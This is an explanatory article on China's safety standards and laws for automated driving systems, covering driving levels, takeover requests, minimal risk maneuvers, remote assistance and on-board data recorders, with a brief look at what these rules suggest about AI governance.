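# What China's Automated Vehicle Safety Standards Signal About Its Wider AI Safety Governance

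## What are automated driving systems, and who makes the rules for them in China?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a vehicle within set conditions. On 30 July 2026, China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for these systems. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced it a few days later, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. An ADS is a form of AI that can kill people when it fails, and China has now set out in some detail how companies may sell one. Does this approach show how China will regulate other kinds of dangerous AI, particularly frontier AI?

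Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier this year will probably no longer count as frontier AI once developers release stronger ones. General-purpose models can write, program, answer questions and operate other software, and their developers cannot list in advance everything that people will do with them. An ADS, by contrast, only drives, and its maker has to state where and when it can do so.

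In March 2026 Zhao Leji, chairman of the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, announced a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law and more research on AI legislation, according to a summary by a legal news service, MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The vehicle rules are further along than the AI legislation, which is still being researched, so it is tempting to use them to predict what the AI rules will look like.

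### Levels 2, 3 and 4

A Chinese national standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), or GB/T 40429-2021, took effect on 1 March 2022. Before then, Chinese carmakers had advertised "L2.5" and even "L2.9" cars, exaggerating what the cars could do while trying to avoid the legal risk of claiming Level 3, as CnEVPost reported in *China's definition of driving automation levels comes into effect* (2022).

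At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver stays responsible for driving. If a mattress falls off a lorry ahead on the motorway, the driver has to see it and react, because a Level 2 system detects and responds to only some objects and events. Level 2 is the automation that most Chinese buyers know. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports a ministry figure of 70.5 percent for passenger vehicles with Level 2 functions in 2026, presumably as a share of new cars.

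A Level 3 system does all the driving within the conditions it is designed for, but a person must be ready to take over. In a traffic jam on a city expressway, for example, the car creeps forward, brakes and steers without the person behind the wheel having to supervise it. When the jam clears and traffic speeds up beyond what the system can handle, the system signals that the person must drive. The taxonomy also requires this person to recognise an obvious vehicle failure that affects driving and take over. Xinhua reported in August 2026 that the first batch of Level 3 cars had begun operating in designated areas in China.

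Level 4 removes the need for that person. Picture a robotaxi with a passenger in the back and nobody in front, when a sensor fails in heavy rain. The system has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself, an action known as a minimal risk maneuver. It may still signal for someone to take over, but the passenger is free to ignore the signal. Some Level 4 vehicles, such as park shuttle buses, have no manual driving function at all. (Level 5 would do the same under any drivable conditions.)

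The taxonomy's definitions of Levels 3 and 4 differ only in the clause on performing the minimal risk maneuver automatically. The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters more for responsibility, because from Level 3 upwards the system, rather than the human, is driving while the function is active.

### Design operating conditions and the takeover request

The term ADS therefore covers Level 3 and above. Engineers outside China use it the same way. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the level numbers used in most of the world, defines an ADS as a Level 3 to 5 system that performs the complete driving task. That task consists of steering, accelerating, braking, and detecting and responding to objects and events. It does not include strategic choices such as where to go.

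Design operating conditions are the conditions in which the maker designed the system to work. Engineers call the conditions outside the car (roads, traffic, weather and light) the operational design domain. The Chinese taxonomy adds the state of the vehicle and of the people in it. Suppose a company designs a Level 3 system for motorways in clear weather, with an alert person in the driver's seat. The car would be outside its design operating conditions if fog came down, a brake caliper failed or that person fell asleep, and any one of these would be enough.

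A level number alone is therefore a limited description of a car. A Level 4 shuttle that circles one campus at walking pace may be much less capable than a Level 3 saloon on a motorway. According to the taxonomy, an accurate description needs both the level and the conditions the system is designed for.

A takeover request is a Level 3 system's signal for the person in the driver's seat to resume driving. English translations of the Chinese standard often call it a "request to intervene". The person who responds takes control from the system and counts as the driver from that moment.

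### Laws, regulations and ministry documents

The rules for these systems have several layers, which differ greatly in legal force. The most detailed public guide to them is *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), on the website NewlyPossible.org. Its compiler used several language models to build it and warns that it is not authoritative, but its description of the basic types of standard agrees with the text of the law.

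The Road Traffic Safety Law is a national law. Such laws rank below only the Constitution, and only the National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee can enact them. The legislature passed this one in 2003 and has made three narrow amendments since. NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, has submitted the first comprehensive revision in over two decades. Government agencies had consulted the public on earlier versions in 2015 and 2021. The revision had its first reading on 25 August 2026, and the public could comment until 26 September. It is still a draft and has no legal force. NPC Observer, a site that tracks the legislature, expects it to pass after three reviews.

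The State Council's administrative regulations rank below the laws. Ministry measures currently govern vehicle approval, but a consultation draft, *道路机动车辆生产准入许可管理条例（征求意见稿）* (regulations on permits for producing road vehicles), would, if adopted, move it up to an administrative regulation.

Chinese ministries issue two kinds of documents, which outsiders often confuse. Formal departmental rules are part of the legal hierarchy. Notices, opinions and guidelines mostly count as "normative documents", which are generally binding but usually cannot create licences, penalties or coercive measures. Many of the documents governing automated driving in China, including those for pilot programmes, fall in or near this weaker category.

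Provinces and authorised cities pass local legislation through their own people's congresses. Beijing and Shenzhen have such legislation for automated vehicles, and Chongqing's took effect on 1 November 2026. Local legislation must conform to national law, but special economic zones such as Shenzhen may adapt certain national provisions within their own territory. This makes Shenzhen a convenient place to try out a rule before the national legislature acts.

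### What makes a standard binding

Technical standards form a separate system. The prefix GB marks a mandatory national standard, GB/T a recommended one, and GB/Z a guiding technical document. Six GB/Z drafts on AI in vehicles are open for comment until 10 December 2026. They cover topics such as risk assessment and the testing of end-to-end driving models.

The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) makes GB standards legally binding. Article 25 bans making, selling, importing or providing a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. A company that breaks this rule bears civil liability, and the authorities enter the breach in its credit record and prosecute it if it is a crime. Other statutes, such as the Product Quality Law, set the penalties.

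Two limits determine which standards the state can make mandatory. First, a mandatory standard must protect health, life, property, national security or the environment, or meet the "basic needs" of economic and social management, which is a broad category. Second, Article 8 of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), the measures on managing mandatory national standards, requires each one to have a specific department that supervises it and a legal basis for acting against violators. A mandatory standard for AI models would also need both.

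GB/T standards start out voluntary: the state "encourages" their use. They can become binding in several ways.

Permits are the most direct way to make recommended standards binding in practice. To pass the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *道路机动车辆生产企业准入审查要求* (2019), the review requirements for vehicle makers, a company must supply vehicles that meet technical standards on safety, the environment, energy saving and theft prevention, along with the ministry's own safety conditions. The clause is not limited to mandatory standards (GB), so a carmaker that wants approval has little reason to argue that a standard is only recommended (GB/T).

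A company can also bind itself to a recommended standard. Chinese firms must publish the numbers of the standards they follow, and Article 27 of the Standardization Law then requires their products to meet those standards. Laws, local rules, procurement terms and contracts can also require compliance with a recommended standard. For example, the draft traffic law relies on the idea of design operating conditions, which would give new legal weight to GB/T 45312-2025, the recommended standard on that subject.

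Finally, the authorities can replace a voluntary standard with a mandatory one. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that the mandatory GB 44721-2026 builds on the voluntary GB/T 44721-2024 and will supersede it. Carmakers had about two years to work with the voluntary standard before the mandatory one appeared.

These are the main regulatory instruments for vehicles as of early December 2026. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) gives the date for the Level 2 standard, and the NewlyPossible guide gives most of the other dates.

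| Instrument | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GB 44721-2026 | Safety of Level 3 and Level 4 ADS | Issued 30 July 2026, not yet effective; takes effect 1 July 2027 |
| GB 44497-2024 | Data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), the on-board recorder | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| GB 44495-2024 | Vehicle cybersecurity | In force since 1 January 2026; covers models newly submitted for approval from 1 July 2026 |
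| GB 44496-2024 | Software updates | In force since 1 January 2026; covers models newly submitted for approval from 1 July 2026 |
| GB 47955-2026 | Level 2 driver assistance | Issued, not yet effective; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Road Traffic Safety Law, revision | Road traffic, with a chapter on automated vehicles | Draft; first reading August 2026 |

### Which ministry controls what

No single agency is in charge of automated driving. A company that wants to run robotaxis has to deal with at least four.

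The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) controls entry to the market. Under its measures on approving vehicle makers and products (*道路机动车辆生产企业及产品准入管理办法*), a company must be approved as a manufacturer before it can apply for approval of a vehicle. MIIT also leads the drafting of most automotive standards, including GB 44721-2026.

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issues national standards together with the Standardization Administration of China. For a mandatory standard, the ministry responsible for the industry proposes the project, organises the drafting and runs the technical review. SAMR decides whether the project may start and gives the standard its number, and the State Council approves the standard or authorises someone else to. SAMR also supervises recalls. Both SAMR and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) have a role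 in software updates, because an update to cars already on the road can change the product that MIIT approved and can also repair a defect that would otherwise require a recall. MIIT's consultation draft *关于进一步加强智能网联汽车准入、召回及软件在线升级管理的通知（征求意见稿）* covers approval, recall and updates in one notice addressed to the local offices of both agencies.

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) runs the police, who register vehicles, issue plates, enforce traffic law and investigate crashes. The *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)* leaves national responsibility for road safety with the MPS. The Ministry of Transport and its local departments license businesses that carry passengers or goods. Under the draft, when an owner registers a vehicle for commercial use, the police would check the vehicle against that licence.

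The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has a small part in governing automated driving. It was one of nine agencies that issued the industry's development plan for 2026 to 2030 in September. It has a far larger role in regulating AI services offered to the public, so cars and chatbots have different lead agencies. Other ministries are involved where the rules touch their areas. For example, the Ministry of Natural Resources, which oversees surveying and mapping, organised two mandatory standards on the location data that connected cars collect. Both take effect on 1 October 2027.

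Cities also divide responsibility among agencies. The Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026) sets out draft local rules for testing and trial services. Under these rules, the industry bureau coordinates and checks whether a vehicle has MIIT approval, the transport bureau handles trial commercial operation, and the traffic police issue temporary plates and deal with crashes. When national ministries disagree over a standard, SAMR organises negotiations, and if those fail the dispute goes to a coordinating body under the State Council.

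### Type approval and self-certification

MIIT's control over market entry makes China a type-approval country, which means that an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it. Because the approval covers the model, individual cars need much less checking. Under the draft traffic law, a new car of an approved model that has passed its factory inspection does not need a separate safety inspection at registration. Type approval lets the regulator see the evidence before sales begin and refuse approval. But the regulator must be able to judge that evidence, which is difficult when the technology's own makers are still learning to test it.

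Under self-certification, the manufacturer decides when its vehicle is ready, declares that it complies with the rules and puts it on sale, and the authority checks afterwards. Canada works this way, as the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* notes, and so does the United States. A self-certifying country still has binding safety standards, and its regulator can investigate a car and force a recall.

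## What must a vehicle do when its automation can no longer drive?

Before the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approves a car with an ADS, it has to judge what the car will do when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design operating conditions. When that happens at 80 km/h, something has to keep driving the car until it stops, whereas a company can usually switch off a malfunctioning chatbot at once.

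At Level 3, the system has to perform a minimal risk maneuver if nobody responds to its takeover request.

MIIT published two drafts of GB 44721-2026 for comment, in February and June 2026. The final text is public and covers remote assistance as well as driving, according to the technology news site TechNode. But most of the detailed commentary in English is about the drafts, and the final wording may differ.

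### Detecting the problem

The recommended standard GB/T 44721-2024, which is still current, requires an ADS to monitor continuously whether it has failed and whether it can still perform the whole driving task. The June draft also required the ADS to monitor whether the car was still within the conditions the system was designed for, according to a summary by the Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese news service.

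The 2024 standard, *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (Code of China's English translation, 2024), names several events that can end automated driving. A "planned takeover event" is one known in advance, such as the end of the motorway on which the system can drive. A "severe ADS failure" is the failure of a key component, such as the main computer. A "severe vehicle failure" is one that affects both automated and human driving, such as a loss of power, failed brakes or a sudden drop in tyre pressure.

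A person can help more in some of these cases than in others. If the motorway ends in two kilometres, the driver has plenty of time and a working car. If the main computer fails, the car may still be drivable by hand, but a backup has to keep it on the road until the driver is ready. If the brakes fail, a takeover request does little good, because the driver can't brake either.

### The takeover request

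A person using Level 3 automation may be reading or watching a film when the signal comes, so they need time to look up, work out what the surrounding traffic is doing and take the controls.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system may start its minimal risk maneuver no earlier than ten seconds after the request began, and it keeps driving until then. If there is a severe failure, the system may start the maneuver immediately.

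Accounts of the Chinese drafts describe the same order of events without giving the driver's response time in seconds. The Internet Info Agency mentions "timely alerts", and EVMagz, an electric-vehicle news site, refers to a driver who fails to respond "within the required timeframe". The law firm Sidley Austin found in *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* that parts of the February draft relied heavily on UN rules and that its Level 3 lane-keeping requirements came from Regulation No. 157. Ten seconds is therefore a sensible guess, but only a guess, at how long a Chinese driver will have to respond.

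The handover can also go wrong. An ADS that relies on radar and laser sensors may be driving at dusk with a misted windscreen, which a human could not do. The 2024 standard therefore requires the system to check that the demister, wipers and lights are in a fit state for human driving. It also lets the system delay or suppress its response to a user's action that would create a critical risk of collision, such as when a driver wakes suddenly and steers towards a lorry. The manufacturer must define in advance when the system may do this.

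### Checking that the driver can respond

Waiting for a sleeping driver to respond to a takeover request wastes ten seconds. The final standard therefore requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver can take over, as MIIT's announcement confirms.

Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters and chief engineer of the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute, told Xinhua in August 2026 that the system must check that the driver is in the driving seat and wearing a seat belt. It must also assess the driver's condition by at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, in cycles of no more than 30 seconds.

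Regulation No. 157 has nearly the same rule. It treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two criteria have each shown the driver to be available within the last 30 seconds.

A car travelling at 80 km/h on a motorway covers about 667 metres in thirty seconds, so a driver could fall asleep and travel some distance before the system detects it. The indicators are also better at detecting sleep than distraction. A driver who stares straight ahead while thinking about something else has open eyes and a raised head, and would probably pass.

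### The minimal risk maneuver at Level 3

If the driver does not take over, the system must stop the car by itself. The June draft also required this when the other conditions for triggering the maneuver were met. The final standard has rules on triggering and performing the maneuver, according to MIIT's announcement.

The Chinese drafts required more than the simplest maneuver, braking in the lane. Under the February draft, a Level 3 system had to be able to change lanes and stop where the car wouldn't obstruct traffic, while keeping the risk to other road users low. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026), on the Malaysian motoring site paultan.org, gives the example of a driver who has had a stroke or passed out. According to EVMagz, the car would switch on its hazard lights on the way to the stop and keep alerting the driver by sound, light or vibration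 until it reached a safe state.

The final standard keeps this destination. Sun told Xinhua that the goal at Level 3 is to move the car to the side of the road, clear of traffic, and stop it. A car with a burst tyre in the middle lane may not achieve this goal.

The 2024 standard already had a chapter on fallback, but its general clause on leaving the design operating conditions requires only "reasonable control strategies". The February draft was more specific, calling for the ability to change lanes and reach a place clear of traffic. The news magazine Caixin described the draft as stricter because it would compel cars to pull over (*China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars*, 2026).

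The legal force has changed from recommended to mandatory. The June draft made the minimal risk maneuver part of the type-approval assessment. New models would have to comply from 1 July 2027, and already approved models from 1 August 2028.

The new requirements also blur the line between Levels 3 and 4. The Chinese taxonomy separates them by whether the system automatically performs a minimal risk maneuver, but a Level 3 system must now do this too, and must be able to pull over rather than just brake. The main remaining difference is that a Level 3 system may rely on an alert person to handle most problems first, so it should rarely need the maneuver.

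Under Regulation No. 157, the hazard lights stay on after the car stops, and the car may not move again without manual input. This prevents a system that has just failed from setting off by itself. In China, the 2024 standard requires an ADS that detects a collision to stop the car unless the manufacturer has stated otherwise, and the February draft also required a stop after a collision.

### How far does the car travel?

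Under Regulation No. 157, the system should also aim to slow down by no more than 4 metres per second every second (4 m/s²) during the minimal risk maneuver. This is firm braking, but only about half of what a modern car can manage in an emergency on a dry road. Gentler braking gives the traffic behind more time to react.

Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, when it issues a takeover request, and the driver does not respond:

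- In ten seconds of waiting, the car travels 22.2 × 10, or about 222 metres.
- Its braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration: 22.2² ÷ (2 × 4), or about 62 metres.
- In all, it travels some 284 metres, and the braking takes between five and six seconds.

The ADS is still driving for the first 222 metres, and it must brake if a lorry stops ahead.

These 284 metres bring the car to a halt in its own lane. If the road has no hard shoulder and the next lay-by is 700 metres ahead, the car has to drive another 416 metres before braking to stop there, which takes almost 19 seconds at 80 km/h. It may also have to cross a lane or two of traffic. The system has to steer, detect other vehicles and judge gaps for almost 19 seconds longer than for a stop in its lane, just after it has detected that something is wrong with it. Where there is a hard shoulder, the car may need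 almost no extra distance, but it still has to change lanes.

Pulling over therefore depends on a car's hardware as well as its software. If a single failure disables the car's sensors or steering, it can only brake. Shanghai's consultation draft on testing automated vehicles explicitly linked the two, requiring Level 3 and Level 4 test cars to have redundant systems and a minimal risk maneuver capable of changing lanes. Regulation No. 157 originally had the car slow down within its lane, and amendments in 2022 extended the regulation to systems that change lanes automatically.

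### Level 4

When a Level 4 system detects a failure, or detects that the car is about to leave its design operating conditions, it must begin the minimal risk maneuver without waiting for anyone. In the Shanghai draft, a Level 3 test car had to be able to call on the driver or switch to minimal-risk operation, whereas a Level 4 car had to be able to switch "immediately".

Sun told Xinhua that a Level 4 vehicle should also aim for a "safe area" clear of traffic, a higher requirement than the roadside at Level 3. A safe area would presumably be a place such as a lay-by or a car park. The difference matters because a robotaxi passenger may well get out after the car stops, and the roadside of an urban expressway may be a narrow strip with lorries passing a metre from the door.

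The February draft's rules for Level 4 were much shorter than those for Level 3, although a Level 4 system has to do more. Sidley found that most of the draft's few numerical criteria applied to Level 3, which had its own appendix for motorways and urban expressways. The Level 4 appendix contained general requirements for planning a path, driving and detecting objects.

The rules for Level 3 are more specific, probably because Level 3 cars all do roughly the same thing on roughly the same roads, and Regulation No. 157 already had numbers to borrow. Level 4 includes robotaxis, delivery lorries and campus shuttles, and a figure that suits one of them may be useless for another. The result is still awkward, because the vehicles with no human to fall back on have the least specific rules.

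### What remote assistants may do

Robotaxi companies employ people in control centres to monitor the vehicles and help when one gets stuck. They can help in two very different ways. In remote assistance, the person gives information or permission and the ADS continues to drive. For example, if a delivery van is blocking the lane, the assistant can confirm that the robotaxi may cross the line to get round it. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over the network.

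The February draft allowed remote assistance in situations that a Level 4 system could not handle, such as collisions, malfunctions and requests from passengers. It limited the assistants' role in driving and required companies to monitor the communication link and manage the information sent over it. The June draft, according to the Internet Info Agency, required a Level 4 system to manage risk by itself, without relying on remote assistance to perform the driving task.

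The limit exists because mobile networks fail. A car that needs a remote human to stop safely cannot do so if it loses its signal in a tunnel, or if a network fault cuts off the whole fleet. Even a good connection has some delay, and a car at 80 km/h travels 11 metres in half a second.

Local rules for tests and trial services give remote staff a larger role. Shanghai's consultation draft required a Level 4 car with nobody aboard to supervise it to support both remote assistance and remote control, and to be able to receive emergency instructions from the traffic police. The operator also needed a backup control link. Chongqing's legislation, in force since 1 November 2026, expressly includes takeover by a remote safety officer through a cloud platform, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

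The local and national rules are compatible because they cover different stages of a product's life. A test vehicle runs an unproven system, so it makes sense to have a human ready to take control. GB 44721-2026 specifies what the product must be able to do by the time companies sell it.

### Numbers and "reasonable"

The 30-second monitoring cycle and the two indicators are unusual among the Chinese rules in being numerical, so a laboratory can test them as pass or fail. Most of the other requirements are qualitative. Half of the 14 general requirements in the 2024 standard use the word "reasonable" or a variant of it. Sidley, working from an AI translation, found that the February draft often used words like "appropriate" and "sufficient" without defining them.

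The February draft also had some requirements that fell between the two. It tied a Level 3 car's speed to how far its sensors could detect objects and how hard it could brake. For example, a car that detects a stationary obstacle at 100 metres and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop in time from about 100 km/h, ignoring any delay before braking. A car with better sensors could go faster. The rule sets no single speed for every car, but an engineer can calculate whether a given car complies.

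There is a good case for the vaguer wording in rules on minimal risk maneuvers. A rule that a car must leave its lane within ten seconds would be easy to test, but it would sometimes force the car into a gap that is too small. Whether a gap is safe depends on the speed of the traffic, the weather and what the driver behind is doing, so the drafters could hardly have listed every case.

The drawback is that the word "reasonable" leaves manufacturers uncertain and gives power to whoever interprets it. Under type approval, that is initially the approving authority. Sidley notes that broad but non-objective requirements may leave that authority considerable discretion. For instance, MIIT could expect more of a minimal risk maneuver as the technology improves, without changing the standard's wording.

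### When stopping is dangerous

A "minimal risk" stop still carries some risk, because a stationary car can cause a crash. On a fast road, drivers behind may not realise in time that a car in their lane has stopped. Hazard lights help, but less in fog or just beyond a bend, and fog may be why the system stopped.

Stopping is more dangerous in a tunnel because many tunnels have no hard shoulder, the light is poor, and a queue behind the stopped car may keep ambulances and fire engines out. If there is a fire, people in the queue may have to escape on foot through smoke. If a car's system is failing as it approaches a tunnel, it might be safer to stop before the entrance. If the car is already inside and can still drive, it might be safer to continue to the exit.

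Another danger is that many vehicles may stop at once. The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software and often depend on the same network, so a single fault, or a single event outside their design operating conditions, can stop dozens of them. This happened to Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Testing one vehicle on a track would not reveal this danger, because each car might perform its own maneuver correctly while the fleet blocks the city's junctions.

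A company may also have too few remote staff when many cars stop at once. Shanghai's new measures on testing and demonstration, in force since 30 October 2026, require by default one remote safety officer for each car with nobody aboard to supervise it. With approval, a company may use one officer for every three cars. That may be enough on a normal day, when few cars need help at once. But if 300 cars stop together, each of the 100 officers has to deal with three, and any car that cannot move will need people on site.

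Article 15 of the measures requires a company to dispatch staff within 15 minutes when its driverless test or demonstration vehicle breaks down and cannot move, according to the summary in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The consultation draft had allowed two hours, with the stated purpose of reducing the vehicle's effect on traffic. The new limit is far stricter, but it applies to when staff leave, not when they arrive, so a company could comply even if its crew then spent an hour in traffic.

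## What must the vehicle record, and who can read it?

When an ADS was driving before a crash, its data may be the only account of the last few seconds, because the police cannot question it as they would a human driver. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) describes this problem. China therefore has a mandatory standard for the on-board recorder, or DSSAD. This standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), or GB 44497-2024, has been in force since January 2026.

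The final standard sets out two types of recorder and the main events that trigger a recording. The figures below, such as recording rates and storage times, come from the 2022 consultation draft and may differ in the final standard.

GB 44497-2024 specifies how a recorder must work, while the general ADS standards determine whether a vehicle must have one. According to Sidley, the February 2026 draft of GB 44721-2026 required one.

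### What triggers a recording

A Type I recorder saves data when particular events happen, while a Type II recorder saves it continuously while the ADS is driving. Passenger cars and light vans may have either type, but buses and heavier lorries must have Type II. The drafting committee gave its reasons in an explanatory note, 汽标委智能网联汽车分标委's *GB《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶数据记录系统》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2022). Makers of commercial vehicles detect crashes in different ways, so no single trigger would suit them all, and some cars with automated driving already recorded continuously.

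Under the draft, both types make a brief time-stamped entry whenever one of these things happens:

- the ADS starts or stops driving, or the driver operates its switch
- the ADS issues a takeover request or begins a minimal risk maneuver
- the ADS or the vehicle has a severe failure.

A Type I recorder also saves a longer series of data when the car crashes or when the ADS requests braking harder than 5 m/s². The final standard keeps both triggers. In the draft, the series starts 15 seconds before the event and ends 5 seconds after it, but it is shorter if the ADS started or stopped driving within that time. The drafters had earlier considered starting the series 5, 10 or 18 seconds before the event. The 10-second proposal came from companies' experience, and the other two came from American research and standards work.

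The crash trigger uses the same threshold as the older event data recorder, which many cars already have. *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, by the British transport research company TRL, notes that such recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. An 1,800 kg car that hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h.

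The braking trigger covers many of these cases because an ADS that detects a pedestrian will usually brake hard. But if the ADS never detects the pedestrian, it may not brake at all, and a Type I recorder might then save no data series for one of the worst failures an ADS can have. A Type II recorder would have the data. The draft let manufacturers add more sensitive triggers to Type I recorders but did not require them to.

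### What the recorder stores

The draft listed these main groups of data for the longer recordings:

| Data | Examples | Minimum rate per second |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion | Speed | 10 |
| | Forward and sideways acceleration | 50 |
| Commands from the ADS | Steering, acceleration, braking, lights | 4 |
| Surroundings | Type, position and relative speed of nearby objects | 10 |
| | Pictures or video from outside the car | 4 |
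| Person in the driver's seat | Whether they are seated, belted and able to take over; use of pedals and steering wheel | 2 |

The recorder must be able to store data on at least nine objects at a time. For each one, it stores the most probable type, as determined by the ADS. Investigators can compare the recorded type with the video to check, for example, whether the ADS classified a cyclist as a parked car.

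Each time-stamped entry contains an event code, the date, the time to the nearest second, the mileage and the location. Investigators can also read the vehicle's identification number and the recorder's software version.

Manufacturers considerably influenced this list. They use different signals to control steering and speed, so the draft let each company record the signals its own system uses. After two rounds of industry comments, the drafters also let companies define the range of values to record for the car's surroundings and the ADS's commands. They left out weather because cars could not measure it accurately enough.

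### Overwriting and surviving a crash

The recorder stores its data in memory that keeps them without power. Under the draft, a Type I recorder must have room for at least five crashes or hard-braking events, and a Type II recorder for at least eight hours of driving. Both must hold at least 2,500 time-stamped entries. If each use of the ADS creates four entries and the owner uses it four times a day, 2,500 entries cover about five months.

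When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest data first, with some exceptions for Type I. Records of hard braking must not overwrite records of crashes, and nothing may overwrite the record of a "locked" crash, one that meets conditions set in the older recorder standard. If locked crashes fill the memory, the recorder may erase them once the manufacturer has stored them all securely on its own servers.

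The draft had no such lock for Type II. A robotaxi that drives 16 hours a day could overwrite its morning data by the evening, so if it brushed a cyclist at 8 a.m. and drove on, someone would have to save that data the same day.

A crash can also cut the recorder's power. In that case, the draft required backup power to save at least the data from before the crash, which are usually the most important for finding its cause.

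The recorder's data must survive a crash test. The drafters explained that laboratories cannot run the ADS during this test, so they can check only that data already in the memory survive. Laboratories separately test whether the recorder captures a crash, for example by sending it a false crash signal. In Chongqing in December 2021, the drafters tried this on a car made by Changan, and the recorder captured every event they triggered.

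The recorder must also protect its data against forgery, alteration and malicious deletion, and log any breach it detects. In the draft's test, a laboratory tries to rewrite and delete the files.

### The older event data recorder

The older device is the event data recorder (EDR). The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Vehicle event data recorder system* (GB 39732-2020) has governed EDRs in passenger cars since January 2022. An EDR records the car and its safety equipment around a crash, whether a person or an ADS is driving. *Data Compliance Assessment of Vehicle Event Data Recorder* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 items that every EDR must store, including speed, braking, the driver's seat belt and the change in speed on impact. An EDR must store another 38 if the car has the relevant equipment. The paper's sample records give a reading every half second for the five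 seconds before impact.

An EDR can therefore show that a car braked, but not whether the ADS issued a takeover request or what it detected ahead.

The two recorders complement each other when a driver takes over just before a crash. Suppose she grabs the wheel two seconds before impact and the ADS switches off. The DSSAD records when the ADS switched off but does not have to record the crash, because the ADS is no longer driving. The EDR covers the last five seconds before impact, including what she did with the pedals.

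The draft's time stamps are accurate only to the second, however. If the ADS switches off and the car crashes within the same second, the time stamps do not show how long the driver had to react.

A mandatory standard also does not guarantee a complete record. Huang and colleagues read the EDRs of cars from four manufacturers after crash tests. In frontal crashes, the cars met 54 to 59 of the 60 requirements the team checked. One car, possibly still in development, recorded a fastened seat belt as unfastened. In a rollover test, for which the standard does not require a record, a car from the same manufacturer stored nothing useful except its identification number. DSSADs are newer and store more kinds of data, so they will probably have similar faults at first.

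### One crash in the record

In a hypothetical crash, a Level 3 car with a Type I recorder is travelling on a motorway at 80 km/h. A maintenance lorry has stopped in the car's lane beyond some roadworks. The ADS reaches the limit of its design operating conditions at the roadworks and issues a takeover request, but the driver does not respond. After ten seconds the car begins a minimal risk maneuver, braking at 4 m/s², and three seconds later it hits the lorry at about 37 km/h.

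| Time | Entry | What investigators learn |
|---|---|---|
| 18:20:05 | Driver operates the switch; ADS starts driving | The ADS is driving from this point |
| 18:42:00 | Takeover request | The request came 13 seconds before the crash |
| 18:42:10 | Minimal risk maneuver begins | The ADS has begun to stop the car by itself |
| 18:42:13 | Crash | There is no entry for the ADS switching off, so it was still driving |

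The draft has no separate item for who is driving, because the drafters decided investigators could work it out from these events. A missing entry could therefore mislead investigators about who was driving.

The longer recording starts at 18:41:58, just before the takeover request. It shows that the driver was in his seat with his belt on and did not touch the pedals or the steering wheel. It also shows that the system classified him as able to take over.

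The record does not show why the driver failed to respond. He might have been asleep without the monitoring system detecting it, or the warning might not have sounded. The draft requires neither video of the driver nor confirmation that the warning sounded.

If the outside video shows the lorry for six seconds before the crash, but the lorry appears among the detected objects only in the last second and a half, investigators know that the ADS detected it late but not why.

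If the ADS uses a neural network to detect objects, the cause of a failure lies in calculations with millions of numbers, which the recorder does not store. The manufacturer could try to reproduce the failure by running the same software on the same sensor data. But the draft does not require raw radar or laser data, and the network may have received far more than the four pictures a second that are recorded. Even if this worked, it might show only that the network fails on lorries like this one in this light, without explaining why. A log of an AI model's inputs and outputs would have the same limitation.

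### Who can read the data

The drafters wanted the authorities to be able to read and interpret the data independently. Under the draft, manufacturers could either use a standard port and protocol or provide another method that outsiders can use without their help, along with a public manual. Otherwise, investigators might have to rely on the company they are investigating to read the data for them.

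This requirement may not apply yet. The draft delayed it, along with the requirements for pictures and backup power, until the 25th month after the standard took effect. If the final standard kept this delay, these requirements will apply to new models from January 2028.

Article 98 of the draft Road Traffic Safety Law would give the police clear powers to obtain a vehicle's data after a crash that happened while the ADS was driving, and would require the manufacturer or importer to cooperate. The China Road Traffic Safety Association already has a voluntary guide to investigating crashes of Level 3 and higher vehicles. A police research centre and the Jiangsu traffic police drafted it with companies including Baidu, which runs robotaxis. Code of China's *Collision vehicle investigation and safety defect analysis guide* (2025), which is for crash and defect investigators more generally, refers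 to the standards for both recorders.

Courts can also order companies to hand over data needed to establish the cause of a crash. The draft law gives the police the power to obtain data, so an injured cyclist would probably have to rely on the police or a court to get it.

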